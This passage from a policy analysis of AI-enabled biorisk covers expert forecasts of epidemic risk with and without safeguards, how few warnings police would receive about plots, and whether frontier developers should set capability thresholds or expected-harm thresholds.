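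If 26 per cent of failed plotters revealed their intentions, there would be about 85 warnings for each successful release today. In the AI scenario there would be 20 if the number of attempts stayed the same and 24 if novices' attempts doubled. Most warnings would come from people without a science degree, because they account for most failures. The few PhDs succeed far more often, so they would give far fewer warnings for each successful release.

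If the number of attackers stayed the same, the police would receive about 0.7 warnings a year both before and after AI, even though the risk had risen fourfold. The main sign of the increase would be that plots got further before they failed. If novices' attempts doubled, the police would receive about 1.4 warnings a year, or seven in five years instead of three or four. But even if attempts had not doubled, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of seven or more warnings in five years. By the time the police had received seven, there would already have been about a one in four chance of a successful release.

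Individual warnings are still valuable because each may allow the police to stop a plot, but they arrive too slowly for a developer to judge whether its threshold is in the right place. Mandatory reporting of failed checks on DNA orders could provide evidence sooner by recording some attempts at the point of purchase, though investigators would have to distinguish these from orders by honest customers with poor paperwork.

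### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger survey of experts and superforecasters that Righetti used for several of his estimates. Participants forecast the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

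| Assumption | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase caused by helping half of non-experts. The AI safeguards include protection against jailbreaks, which trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. The Forecasting Research Institute says the package also requires frontier models to stay proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download them. For biology, major economies would require companies to screen customers and orders.

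The experts were therefore forecasting for a world where a determined person could not simply switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Their forecast is encouraging about joint action by governments and companies, but it does not show that one company's refusals would achieve the same.

The forecasts also suggest that the median expert did not expect many new attackers. In the GovAI model, raising science graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 50 per cent would give them a 1.6 per cent chance of causing an epidemic each year if their attempts stayed fixed, and a nearly 5 per cent chance if attempts rose with an elasticity of 0.29. The experts' forecast of 1.25 per cent is closer to the 1.6 per cent estimate. The comparison is rough, because the GovAI model counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, and the experts may have disagreed with Righetti's other assumptions.

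The experts' forecast was higher if AI scored well on a troubleshooting test than if half of non-experts could make influenza. This is odd, because novices being able to make a virus seems more direct evidence of danger than a test score. Perhaps the experts thought that AI able to match top virologists would also help skilled attackers, or the difference may just be noise in a small survey.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. According to the experts' conditional forecast, estimates should have risen to about 1.5 per cent. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group about a similar event, the median estimate was only 0.3 per cent, even before the group knew the disappointing trial results. A developer should be cautious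 about basing a threshold on how worried experts say they would be if a model passed a test, because they may be less worried than that once one does.

### Capability thresholds or expected-harm thresholds

The best argument for a capability threshold is that a company can test whether a model meets it, while no trial can measure motive. If the rule let a company use its own estimate of motive, the company could avoid almost any restriction by choosing a low enough estimate. A rule based on capability is harder to manipulate and easier for outsiders to check.

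A capability threshold is simpler to test if its definition leaves out motive, but setting it still involves a guess about motive. In the GovAI scenario, a developer that acts only after graduates' laboratory success has risen by 10 points accepts up to 7,800 extra expected deaths a year at the central estimate of willingness to attack. That upper limit is 780 if willingness is a tenth of the estimate and 78,000 if it is ten times the estimate.

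*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for analysing the whole chain from access to materials through to deployment, instead of relying on tests of a model's biological knowledge. It also calls for more precise threat models of how AI could lead to physical harm. A precise threat model would have to specify the attacker, which would make clear which of the four cases it assumes, but data on how many such attackers there are would still be missing.

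OpenAI could use its existing definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Righetti argues that his scenario would meet it. He values each life at about $8.75 million, so 12,000 extra expected deaths a year come to about $100 billion. But the results at the two ends of the willingness range, 4,000 and 104,000 deaths, also count as "thousands". The definition also doesn't specify a probability, so it is unclear how it should apply to a small chance of a huge epidemic.

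*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar criticism and gives OpenAI only partial credit for the definition. It finds that OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to severe harm, and recommends that OpenAI specify how many thousands of deaths it means.

Proposals for thresholds based directly on risk are still at an early stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) develops ideas for common thresholds across companies and treats cyberattacks as a case where expected harm can be calculated, though with substantial uncertainty about the inputs. Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to check such calculations against real losses, but there are no real losses from epidemic attacks to use in the same way.

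The choice of baseline matters for either kind of threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each new model with existing AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If ten successive models each added 900 expected deaths a year, each would stay under a limit of 1,000, but together they would add 9,000. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools and Google's baseline without generative AI both avoid this problem.

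The two approaches could be combined. A body outside the companies would publish a limit on expected harm and a range for willingness, and convert them into an amount of uplift. The companies would then test only for that uplift. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to reduce uncertainty about willingness because they have private information. If their estimate changed, the body would move the trigger without changing the tests. It could also set a separate trigger for PhDs, so that the tests would detect a model that helped only experts.

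Governments could also use expected harm to compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost. Righetti favours targeted measures, such as adding filters, controlling access and removing dangerous material from training data, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. The seat belt comparison is most convincing near the middle of his willingness range. At the top, a safeguard that removed 90% of the added risk would still leave about 10,000 extra expected deaths a year.

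A body that used only the central estimate of willingness would set the trigger too high. Expected harm is proportional to the average rate of willingness, and the small chance of a very high rate pulls that average above the central estimate. If Righetti's range for science graduates describes a lognormal distribution, the default in his survey tool, the average is about 0.08 per million a year, nearly three times the central value. At that rate, with a fixed number of attempts, the limit of 1,000 deaths corresponds to a rise of about half a percentage point in graduates' laboratory success. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably. The companies would therefore have to act on less direct evidence, such as benchmark scores or gains at individual laboratory steps, long before a trial could show that a model had reached the limit.
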